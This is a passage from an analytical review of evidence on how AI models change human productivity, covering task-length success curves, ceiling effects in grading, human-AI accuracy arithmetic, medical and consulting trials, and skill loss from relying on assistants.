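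The models reached that standard 60% of the time, and a task ten times longer lowered the chance by only about 6.6 percentage points. In the fitted curve, the logarithm of the odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in length. When the researchers fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, it fell by 1.08, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 34%. The researchers call the steep pattern a crashing wave, because models quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a given length to nearly always succeeding. They call the flat pattern a rising tide, because models improve on tasks of every length together.

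Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. The success rate of the leading models rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year on tasks lasting from five minutes to 24 hours. The fitted curve for all models puts success at about 65% on half-hour tasks and 57% on eight-hour tasks. If a better model adds ten points to each, the speedup in the time equation rises from 1.5 to 1.8 on the short task (18%) and from 1.8 to 2.2 on the long one (22%). A trial with short tasks would therefore understate the gain only slightly.

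The study also found that models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) beat smaller ones by more on short tasks than on long ones, which contradicts the idea that a larger model's advantage grows with task length. Merali sorted models by training compute, which tends to increase with model size, so short tasks should have been a good place to look for the effect.

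How much this weakens the argument depends on whether the curve is really that flat. Workers estimated the task lengths themselves, and errors in their estimates would flatten the curve. But Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference from METR's result. Subject matter doesn't explain the difference either, since the slope for computer and mathematical jobs was −0.29, close to the average for all jobs.

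A better explanation may be how closely the steps of a task depend on one another. In the first version of the paper, Mertens and colleagues derive the fitted curve from a model in which a task fails at the first fatal error in a chain of dependent steps. The curve is steep if longer tasks have much longer chains, and flat if they mostly have more parts that don't affect one another. When an agent debugs a complex program, each fix may expose a new fault, so an early mistake can ruin everything after it. A weak paragraph in a project report does less damage to the rest.

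The survey's set-up probably also made long tasks easier. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the researchers asked for answers of at most 700 words. One task, which a worker judged to take a week, was to design a nine-month leadership programme for a factory with 1,200 employees. Much of that week would go into collecting information and negotiating with managers and the union, none of which the model had to do. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit would, if anything, have hurt performance more on long tasks and so made the curve steeper, but a short answer also leaves out many steps at which a model could fail. The slope for whole jobs is therefore likely to be steeper than −0.27, though perhaps not as steep as in METR's software tasks.

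### Faster work on short tasks

Short tasks have still shown some improvement. Merali's translators worked faster with better models, and the office professionals probably did too. If the models already did these tasks well, people must have saved the time on specifying the task (s) and checking the answer (c). A newer model may need fewer instructions or write answers that are easier to check. If specifying and checking the 30-minute task took 6 minutes instead of 9, the highest possible speedup would rise from 3.3 to 5.

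The office tasks were not saturated either, since the models' own grades on them kept rising. Saturation therefore does not explain why the grades of people who used the models did not rise. It will matter more in trials that compare two recent models, because both can do a half-hour task nearly every time.

### What longer trials would cost

Time horizons can't replace trials with people because they give estimates of p but not of s or c. To measure s and c, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, checking and repairing during tasks that take several hours or days.

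The most expensive design compares people who have AI with people who don't. If two people without AI each did fifty 32-hour tasks, their 3,200 hours would cost $320,000 at $100 an hour, before counting the group with AI. People willing to work without AI are also hard to find, and METR's trial with software developers broke down partly because many of them no longer wanted to do so.

Reusing tasks for which researchers already have unassisted human times would be far cheaper, because they would pay people only for the assisted work. Fifty tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost about $5,000 for each new model. However, METR's suite has few long tasks with measured times, and models can now do many of its tasks without help, so a trial on those tasks would show little about what the person adds. The tasks must also stay out of the models' training data.

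Comparing an old model with a new one avoids the need for an unaided group and allows researchers to use new tasks. The cost depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that one standard deviation in people's times is a factor of two, and that the new model cuts everyone's time by the same proportion. By the earlier rule of thumb for the size of a trial, detecting a rise in success from 95% to 100% on the half-hour task would take about 320 people per group, working just over 100 hours in all. Detecting a rise from 30% to 70% on the eight-hour task would take 18 people per group, working 180 hours in all. At $100 an hour, the trial with the half-hour task would cost about $10,500 and the one with the eight-hour task $18,000, but 36 skilled people are much easier to recruit than 640.

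If success instead falls as gradually with task length as Mertens and colleagues found, detecting their ten-point improvement would take about 275 people per group and 165 hours on the half-hour task, but 195 per group and almost 1,600 hours on the eight-hour task. The long trial would cost about $160,000, nearly ten times as much, to detect almost the same proportional gain.

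## Ceiling effects in scores, tasks and skilled workers

Short tasks limit how much time a better tool can save. Measured quality can also stop rising, for any of three reasons. A scale ceiling hides real improvement, because a judge who can award at most 7 gives the same grade to very good work and to outstanding work. The other two ceilings prevent improvement. At a task ceiling, no better result exists, as when an answer is already correct or a support ticket is already closed. At a worker ceiling, the person already does what the tool suggests.

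### When grades run out

Suppose experts grade reports out of 7 and record anything better than a 7 as 7. The true quality of the reports follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If a new tool raises the true average from 6 to 7, the recorded average rises by only 0.63. If the next tool raises it from 7 to 8, the recorded average rises by 0.37, although both tools improved the work by the same amount.

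| True average | Recorded average | Share of reports graded 7 | Standard deviation of recorded grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.94 | 9% | 1.38 |
| 6 | 5.77 | 25% | 1.18 |
| 7 | 6.40 | 50% | 0.88 |
| 8 | 6.77 | 75% | 0.54 |

In the table, grades bunch at the top and their spread shrinks, which are both signs of a scale ceiling. A third sign is that only low scorers gain. If the top grade is 7 and every report improves by one point, a report worth 5 gains the full point, one worth 6.5 gains half a point, and one worth 7 gains nothing. But a worker ceiling also shrinks the spread and limits the gains to low scorers, so bunching is the best evidence of a scale ceiling. Bunching is hard to check because many papers publish only average grades.

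Reporting effects in standard deviations can hide part of the problem. Dividing each recorded gain by the standard deviation of the grades with the older tool gives 0.53 for the first improvement and 0.42 for the second, when both should be 0.67. The second gain is two fifths smaller than the first in points but only a fifth smaller in standard deviations, because the ceiling has also shrunk the standard deviation.

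The office professionals in Merali's trial scored about 4.35 out of 7 with both weak and strong models. A scale ceiling doesn't explain this, since the best models alone scored above 6 on the same scale. The professionals' grades had a standard deviation of 1.8. If they roughly follow a bell curve, fewer than 10% would be at the maximum, and a true improvement of one point would raise the recorded average by about 0.85. The models' own grades are closer to the maximum, so a repeat of the trial with stronger models might need harder tasks to measure how much the models had improved.

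Merali's earnings figures have a lower ceiling than the grades. Work graded 5 or 7 earned $30, so an improvement from 5 to 7 did not raise total earnings.

Setting harder tasks is the simplest remedy for a scale ceiling. If a harder brief makes every report two points worse, the improvement from 7 to 8 becomes an improvement from 5 to 6, and the recorded gain rises from 0.37 to more than 0.8. But very hard tasks bunch grades at the bottom of the scale, and they may not resemble people's normal work.

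Experimenters can also ask judges to pick the better of two reports on the same brief, without knowing which tool produced which. In the example, the better tool's report would win about 68% of the time, whether the true averages were 6 and 7 or 7 and 8, provided that the judges recognized true quality. With grades, 37% of the pairs would tie at 7 in the second case. To convert the win rate into an effect, the experimenter finds the point on a standard bell curve with 68% of the area below it, which is 0.47, and multiplies by the square root of 2. This gives the true effect, 0.67 standard deviations. Judges may still prefer longer or more polished reports, and a win doesn't show whether the improvement was worth paying for.

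Measures with no maximum, such as sales, avoid the ceiling. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a regularly updated review by Imas, describes an experiment by Ju and Aral in which 2,310 participants, each working with another person or an AI, made 11,138 advertisements. Ju and Aral then measured how often people clicked on the ads. An ad can almost always attract more clicks, but clicks depend on much besides the ad's quality, so such experiments need a lot of data.

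### When the task has no better answer

If a tool always copies the right date from an invoice, a better tool cannot copy it more accurately, and a longer scale or better judges would not change that. The remaining gains are in speed, cost or other tasks.

Some support-centre scores leave limited room for improvement. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) covers 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. Before they had an AI assistant, agents resolved 82% of their chats. The assistant raised that by 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance, and customer satisfaction hardly changed from 80 on a scale that ends at 100. Resolved chats per hour, which have no fixed maximum, rose by about 15% from an average of 1.97, because agents finished each chat sooner and handled more at once. There was still some room for better quality,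 since 18% of chats went unresolved, but the researchers could not tell how many of those any agent could have resolved.

Medical screening has a similar limit. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women, which Imas also describes, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women with or without AI, so AI could have added at most 1.5 points. With AI, cancers found rose from 262 to 338 and scan readings fell by 44%. Measuring only the share of healthy women cleared would have shown no benefit.

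### When the worker already knows

The developer of the support agents' assistant took an early OpenAI GPT model and trained it further on the company's own chats, marking those from top performers so that the model would learn to favour their style. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents were free to ignore it, and followed about 38% of its suggestions.

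Most agents who got the assistant received it between autumn 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT. The company had too few trainers and licences to give it to everyone at once, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. This rollout was not randomized, but the results were similar in an August 2020 pilot, in which the company randomly chose about half of some 50 agents to get the assistant.

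With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more chats per hour, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. Agents with less than a month's experience gained 0.7 chats per hour, and those with more than a year's gained nothing. The researchers found no strong sign that these differences came partly from regression to the mean, in which agents who had a bad month before getting the assistant would have recovered anyway.

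The top agents' resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have distracted them or tempted them to accept an easy suggestion instead of writing a better reply. Top agents nevertheless followed its advice more often over time. Their reliance on its advice could also hold back later versions of the assistant, which learn from the best agents' chats.

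The assistant had learned mainly from the company's best agents, so they could learn little from it. Suppose a top agent can solve 80 of 100 problems, a new agent can solve 50 of those 80, and the tool can solve the same 80 as the top agent. The new agent can gain up to 30 problems and the top agent none. If a better tool can solve those 80 and ten more that no agent could, the top agent can gain ten. The ceiling on a worker's gains therefore depends on the tool as well as the worker, and a stronger model can raise it.

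Several later experiments also found larger gains for weaker workers. According to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), GPT-4 improved the work of the less skilled half of 758 consultants by about 43% and that of the more skilled half by 17%. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the weaker half started lower. If the halves had started with average scores of 4 and 6, for example, they would have gained 1.7 points and 1 point. In the paper's own experiment, 1,174 adults in Argentina worked on a business problem, some with an assistant based on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Imas reports that people with less education gained 1.24 standard deviations and people with more education 0.83. The better-educated people still gained a lot, so they were not at a ceiling.

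### When skilled people gain more

Imas lists a Google study as an exception in which experienced programmers gained more. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 96 of the company's software engineers to do a programming task with or without AI in the summer of 2024. The engineers with AI had three tools, which completed code as they typed, adjusted pasted code to fit, and changed code according to written instructions. They took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for those without AI. After adjustment for experience and other factors, AI reduced the time by about 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more.

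The difference between junior and senior engineers could easily be chance (p = 0.706). AI appeared to save about 35% of the time for people who coded at least five hours a day and 13% for the rest, but that difference was only as large as its standard error. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that experienced engineers gain more.

Daniotti and colleagues (2026) used a program that recognizes AI-written code to study developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. According to Corvinus University, AI had increased experienced US developers' commits (saved code changes) by 6.2% by the end of 2024, while less experienced developers had no meaningful gain. The less experienced used AI in 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the experienced (Utrecht University, *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*), so the difference did not come from beginners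 using AI less. Since developers chose how much to use AI, the study can't fully separate AI's effect from other differences between them.

In an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, which Imas also describes, a randomly chosen group received advice from a GPT-4 assistant over WhatsApp for five months. On average, the advice had no clear effect on revenue or profit. Results improved by roughly 15% among owners whose businesses had been doing well and fell by 8 to 10% among those who had been struggling.

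*Verified, not generated* (2026) explains that AI narrows differences in skill when it supplies knowledge that weaker users lack, or works on tasks where its answers are reliably good. It widens them when users have to judge which answers to trust, as the Kenyan owners did. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, similarly concludes that less skilled people gain most on well-defined tasks and that more skilled people tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended.

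How much people gain from AI may also depend on their skill at using it. In Anand and Idan's *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), people randomly assigned to study a technical subject with a language model did better on average than people who used traditional materials. Their ability to get useful answers from the model, and to filter and check those answers, predicted how much they gained, but their grades and prior knowledge did not. People who were poor at using the model this way gained little or did worse.

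This may matter more with coding agents, which write and run code themselves instead of only suggesting the next line. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter summary of research on the code editor Cursor, each additional 6.6 years of experience was associated with a 6% higher rate of accepting the agent's code. With the older autocomplete, less experienced programmers accepted more of its suggestions. Accepting code is only a rough sign of benefit, because people also accept bad code.

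Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session and rated how well the user understood the task. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a program must follow would count as an expert. Sessions by novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher, so basic competence accounted for most of the difference. But experts would also succeed more often without the agent, so these figures don't show who gained more from it. The ratings of expertise and success also came from the same transcripts, so they may not be independent.

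In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted a tool and matched them with similar developers from a year earlier.

| Tool | Least active quarter | Most active quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, 2022 | 85% more commits | 21% more commits |
| Interactive agents, 2025 | 217% more commits | 62% more commits |
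| Autonomous agents, 2025 | 105% more commits | 7% more commits |

The figures for autonomous agents measure commits written by the agents themselves, as a share of the developer's earlier output. They are in addition to the gain from interactive agents.

Interactive agents raised weekly commits by 217% among the least active developers, by far the largest percentage gain, and by 62% among the most active. But the least active had made only about 0.4 commits a week before adopting the agents, so they gained less than one, while the most active had made about 21 and gained about 13. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed in relative terms but widened by about 12 commits a week in absolute terms.

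Among the most active developers, the gain was 62% with interactive agents, about three times the gain with autocomplete. We would expect this pattern if better tools raised the worker ceiling, although activity is not the same as skill and different people adopted each tool. Some of the increase may also reflect busy periods in which developers tend to try new tools. Demirer and colleagues found that developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI for packaging software, made 23% more commits. An effect of that size could account for most of the gain with autocomplete, but for much less of the gain with interactive agents.

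## How users lose part of what a better model offers

Better models did not raise the grades of Merali's office professionals, and none of these ceilings explains why. The models' improvement was lost at some point as the professionals used them.

A little arithmetic shows how that can happen. Let a be the probability that the model gives the right answer. When it does, the user keeps that answer with probability k. When it gives a wrong answer, the user repairs it with probability r. The person and the model together are then right with probability

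a·k + (1 − a)·r

If users working with a model reach the right answer with probability k when the model is right and r when it is wrong, each one-point gain in the model's accuracy raises theirs by k − r points. With k = 0.75 and r = 0.4, improving the model from 60% to 90% raises users' accuracy from 61% to 71.5%, about a third of the model's improvement. Users with the weaker model are slightly more accurate than that model alone, but users with the stronger one are 18.5 points less accurate than it is alone.

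Users who accept everything keep all of the model's right answers and repair none of its wrong ones (k = 1, r = 0), so they get the whole improvement from a better model but add nothing to it. Users who ignore the model are about as likely to be right when it is wrong as when it is right, so k equals r and a better model doesn't change their accuracy. For users between these extremes, the user and model together beat the model alone only while the model's accuracy, a, is below r/(r + 1 − k), which is 61.5% in the example. A more careful user, who keeps 95% of right answers and still repairs 40% of wrong ones, stays ahead until the model's accuracy reaches 89%.

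The formula treats *k* and *r* as fixed, but people may check a good model less carefully than a bad one. In the formula, *a* is the model's accuracy on what the user typed, which can be much lower than its accuracy on a complete description of the problem.

### Right answers that doctors did not use

Medical trials are useful for studying these losses because the cases have known answers and researchers can also test the model alone. The best-known trial, now mainly of historical interest, is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and a random half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose the most likely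 one and proposed next steps.

Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest this gap arose because physicians wrote worse prompts than the researchers, who had refined theirs beforehand and pasted in the whole case. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test this explanation. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, which rewarded long lists of evidence that a model can write in seconds.

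The same group's second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 physicians how they would treat patients in five cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) had 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists in France, diagnose difficult kidney cases. One group worked without AI. Members of the other group answered first, then saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. The right diagnosis was among the clinician's top three in 37.2% of answers without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1% on the same measure, so the clinicians who used it gained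 about half of its 40-point lead over those working without AI.

Clinicians switched to the right diagnosis in only 85 of the 178 cases where their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion. Even if GPT-5 had agreed with all 69, the clinicians would have ended up right in only about 62% of the cases where it was right, so k was lower than in the example above. The clinicians rarely adopted the model's errors, but their caution also led them to reject many good suggestions.

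The 20-point gain is more reliable than the AI group's improvement from 25.4% to 57.5%. That group's first answers were much worse than those of the clinicians without AI, perhaps because its members knew help was coming. The group without AI also lacked the reference sources that Goh's control group had, which may partly explain why this trial found a larger benefit.

An experiment with radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, may help explain why experts reject good suggestions. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading.

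Users can give an AI's prediction too little weight, or they can count evidence they share with the AI twice. Suppose half of all patients have a disease. A radiologist's own reading of a scan gives odds of 3 to 1 that the patient is healthy, and the AI's prediction gives odds of 9 to 1 that the patient is ill. If the two are independent, the combined odds are 3 to 1 for illness, but a radiologist who treats the AI's 9 to 1 as only 3 to 1 is left undecided. Now suppose the radiologist and the AI both give odds of 3 to 1 for illness because of the same shadow on the scan. The combined odds should be little more than 3 to 1, but a radiologist who counts the two as separate evidence gets 9 to 1 and is far too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this second mistake correlation neglect, and lists it among the factors that determine whether a person, an AI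 or the two together should make a decision.

People with weaker views of their own may accept more of what a model offers. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model named the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one.

### What the user leaves out

In these trials the researchers had already written a clear summary of each case, but patients have to describe their own symptoms, often without knowing which ones matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people do this. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Three groups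 each used a different chatbot, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website.

Given the full description, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

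Bean and colleagues read the conversations to find out where correct answers were lost. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter of the models' success was lost before users had an answer to accept or reject. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. Users added more in 7 of those 16, sometimes because the model asked. The models could also be inconsistent. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

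The second loss was larger, with about half of the relevant conditions that came up never reaching the final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so picking from the suggestions at random would have worked almost as well.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what patients say and a well-described case. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. The paper cites an old study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

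Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now out of date. A newer model may ask better questions and present its suggestions more clearly, and either would help users more than extra medical knowledge. But developers can't easily check this without recruiting people. When the researchers had a model play the patient instead of human participants, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on particular scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

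### Accepting wrong answers

Users accept wrong answers as well as losing right ones, so persuading them to trust the model would not fully solve the problem. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, includes a task that the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would fail. In 2023, 373 of the consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer.

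Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got the task right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and a short training in writing prompts. On average, the share was 19 percentage points lower with AI. GPT-4 was usually wrong on this task, so a was close to zero and these percentages are roughly values of r.

The consultants with AI also finished sooner. Those without the training took 31 minutes and those with it took 26, compared with 38 for consultants without AI. Graders who had not been told the right answer rated the AI users' recommendations as more coherent, even when those recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged the reports by how well they read would therefore have been more likely to approve a mistake.

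The training helped on 18 other tasks that GPT-4 could do well. Trained consultants scored 5.86 out of 10 on these, compared with 5.68 for people who had GPT-4 without training and 4.38 for people without AI. Making people readier to use a model's answers would produce this pattern, since it raises k and lowers r. The evidence is limited, because the study had only one task that was difficult for GPT-4, and the extra harm from training on that task could be chance (p ≈ 0.08).

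The table shows how such a change affects joint accuracy. The cautious user has the values from the first example, and the trusting user keeps more right answers but corrects fewer wrong ones.

| Model's accuracy | Cautious user (k = 0.75, r = 0.4) | Trusting user (k = 0.9, r = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50.5% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 61% | 60% |
| 90% | 71.5% | 82.5% |

More trust helps when the model's accuracy is above 62.5% and hurts when it is below, but users often can't tell in advance which kind of task they have. To do better on both kinds, they have to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which means raising k without lowering r.

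A better model can even make the pair perform worse if people check it less. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recruiters given a high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. In the formula, if a rises from 60% to 70% while r falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and k stays at 0.75, joint accuracy falls from 61% to 58.5%.

Expertise only partly protects users from wrong AI suggestions. The same review describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. More experienced radiologists did better, but they also made many more mistakes than usual.

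Explanations haven't reliably helped either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice did not remove the effect. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In another, people who read arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong, but not overall.

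Some training may work. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which physicians who took a course on AI before using a model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for physicians without the model. The gain was much larger than in Goh's first trial, though the trials differed in many other ways.

### When a pair can beat both members

The broadest evidence on earlier systems is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who later produced the larger *AutoAnalysis*. It covers 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023, some of which also support the contrast between stronger people and stronger AI in the section on better models. People with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of studies, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, but on average they scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. They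 tended to fall below that level when making decisions and exceed it when creating content, as Recchia and colleagues note.

Most of those experiments used simple classifiers rather than modern language models, and the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear loss or gain. But the average shortfall in *AutoAnalysis* was larger, at 0.35. The two collections contain different experiments, so this doesn't prove that the shortfall is growing. The formula does predict that it will grow as models improve, because a stronger model is more likely to have passed the point at which an average user makes its answers worse.

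How much could a perfect judge add? If the pair can only choose between the person's answer and the model's, they are right at most whenever one of them is. Consider yes-or-no questions that a person gets right 60% of the time and a model 90%. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) write the chance that both are wrong as

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero, both are wrong 4% of the time, and the best possible result is 96%. If ρ is 0.3, both are wrong 8.4% of the time and the best possible result is 91.6%, barely above the model alone.

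With that correlation, the person and the model disagree on about 332 of every 1,000 questions. The model is right on 316 of these and the person on 16. To beat the model, the person has to overrule it on more questions from the 16 than from the 316. Someone who has no good way to tell the two groups apart should never overrule it.

Guo and colleagues derive a threshold for ρ above which, they conclude, no rule for combining two answers based on each side's confidence can beat the better member. The threshold falls as the number of possible answers rises. In data on people and AI models classifying images, it was 0.74 for two categories and 0.20 for sixteen. These numbers are probably a poor guide to strong models, because the formula is exact only when both members do little better than chance. For two members who are each right 80% of the time, it gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation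 cannot exceed 1.

The bounds also show that confidence matters. If a model is more confident when it is right, users have a reason to accept some answers and check others. The theory does not cover conversations in which the person and the model work out an answer that neither had at first.

Some teams of people and AI do outperform each of their members. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answered quiz questions with two AI models. The people alone were right on slightly more than a third of the questions, and someone who always knew which model to pick would have been right on about three quarters. The teams were right on 81.7%. Only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both models' suggestions, so those answers probably account for most of the seven-point gain over always picking the right model.

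Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler way for people to improve on a model's results. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people using a model beat both people and the model working alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest could do as well without noticing any of the model's mistakes. That advantage shrinks as models become able to answer more of the questions people can.

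### Moving the human step

One response is to change how the person and the model work together. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 physicians and cases in the same format as Goh's. They built a version of GPT-4 that assessed each case itself, compared its assessment with the physician's, and summarized where the two agreed and disagreed. The physicians pasted in the whole case, so they left out no details.

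Physicians who consulted the AI first averaged 85%. Those who answered first, using ordinary reference sources, averaged 75% initially and 82% after consulting the AI. The AI alone scored 87% to 90%, depending on which of the paper's figures is used, which was not significantly different statistically from the scores of the physicians who used it. This is a much better result than Goh's, although the physicians may have been more used to AI a year later. The summary did not quite work as intended, because the AI's assessment was meant to be independent but seemed to be influenced by the physician's answers when it had them.

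Even this design left the pair no better than the model alone. To do better, a firm or hospital may have to choose which cases people review. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. It marks 200 as doubtful and is right on 120 of those and 780 of the rest. If a reviewer who keeps 75% of the model's right answers (k = 0.75) and corrects 40% of its wrong ones (r = 0.4) checks everything, 715 cases end up right. If the reviewer checks only the doubtful cases, 902 do, with a fifth of the work. That is only two more than the model gets right alone, but it avoids the loss from reviewing the other 800.

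MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial from the previous section that Imas summarizes, is the best real example of work redesigned in a similar way. Normally, two radiologists read every woman's mammogram. In the AI group, a program marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Readings fell by 44%, from about 2.1 per woman to 1.2.

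The radiologists still found 29% more cancers, and they found 5.5 per 1,000 readings instead of 2.4. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers that were known by the time of the next round, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening. Adding the AI to the old routine might also have found more cancers, but two radiologists would still have read every mammogram.

The benefit to patients is less certain. The 76 additional cancers are too many to be chance, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings (82 compared with 93), a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial also took place in one country with experienced radiologists, and it had no AI-alone group, so it can't show how the program would have performed without the radiologists.

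MASAI reduced the human step but still had at least one radiologist read each mammogram. Removing that step looks attractive when a model is very accurate. If a model is right 95% of the time and a reviewer corrects 40% of its mistakes, reviewing everything raises accuracy only if the reviewer keeps at least about 98% of the model's right answers. No group in these diagnostic trials came close to keeping that many.

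But a model's score on prepared cases can greatly overstate how well it would do alone, which is what firms need to know when deciding whether to let AI work alone. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine. The models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

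## When the tool replaces practice

All of these losses occur while people are using a tool. Regular use can also change what people can do without it, because they learn many skills by doing the steps the tool now does for them.

Suppose a junior programmer has 100 bugs to fix each month. Last year's assistant fixed 40 of them, and the programmer had to work out the other 60. This year's assistant fixes 90, so the programmer finishes much sooner but works out only ten, a sixth as much practice as before. Without the assistant, this programmer may do worse than one who trained with the older version.

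Practice falls in this way only if the tool does the step instead of helping the person do it. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, describe an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues tested this with high school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later unaided exams. Students whose version of GPT-4 gave only tutor-style guidance avoided the harm.

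### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, looked for the same effect in 52 software engineers, more than half of whom had coded for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

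People who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, but with 26 people in each group the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

In return, people with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the saving, since four people without AI ran out of time on the second program while everyone with AI finished. Some people also spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

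The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had made more errors while programming and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. Programmers need the same skill to catch a model's mistakes, so losing it would lower r, the chance that a user repairs a wrong answer.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI by how they had used it.

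| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and check errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
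| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

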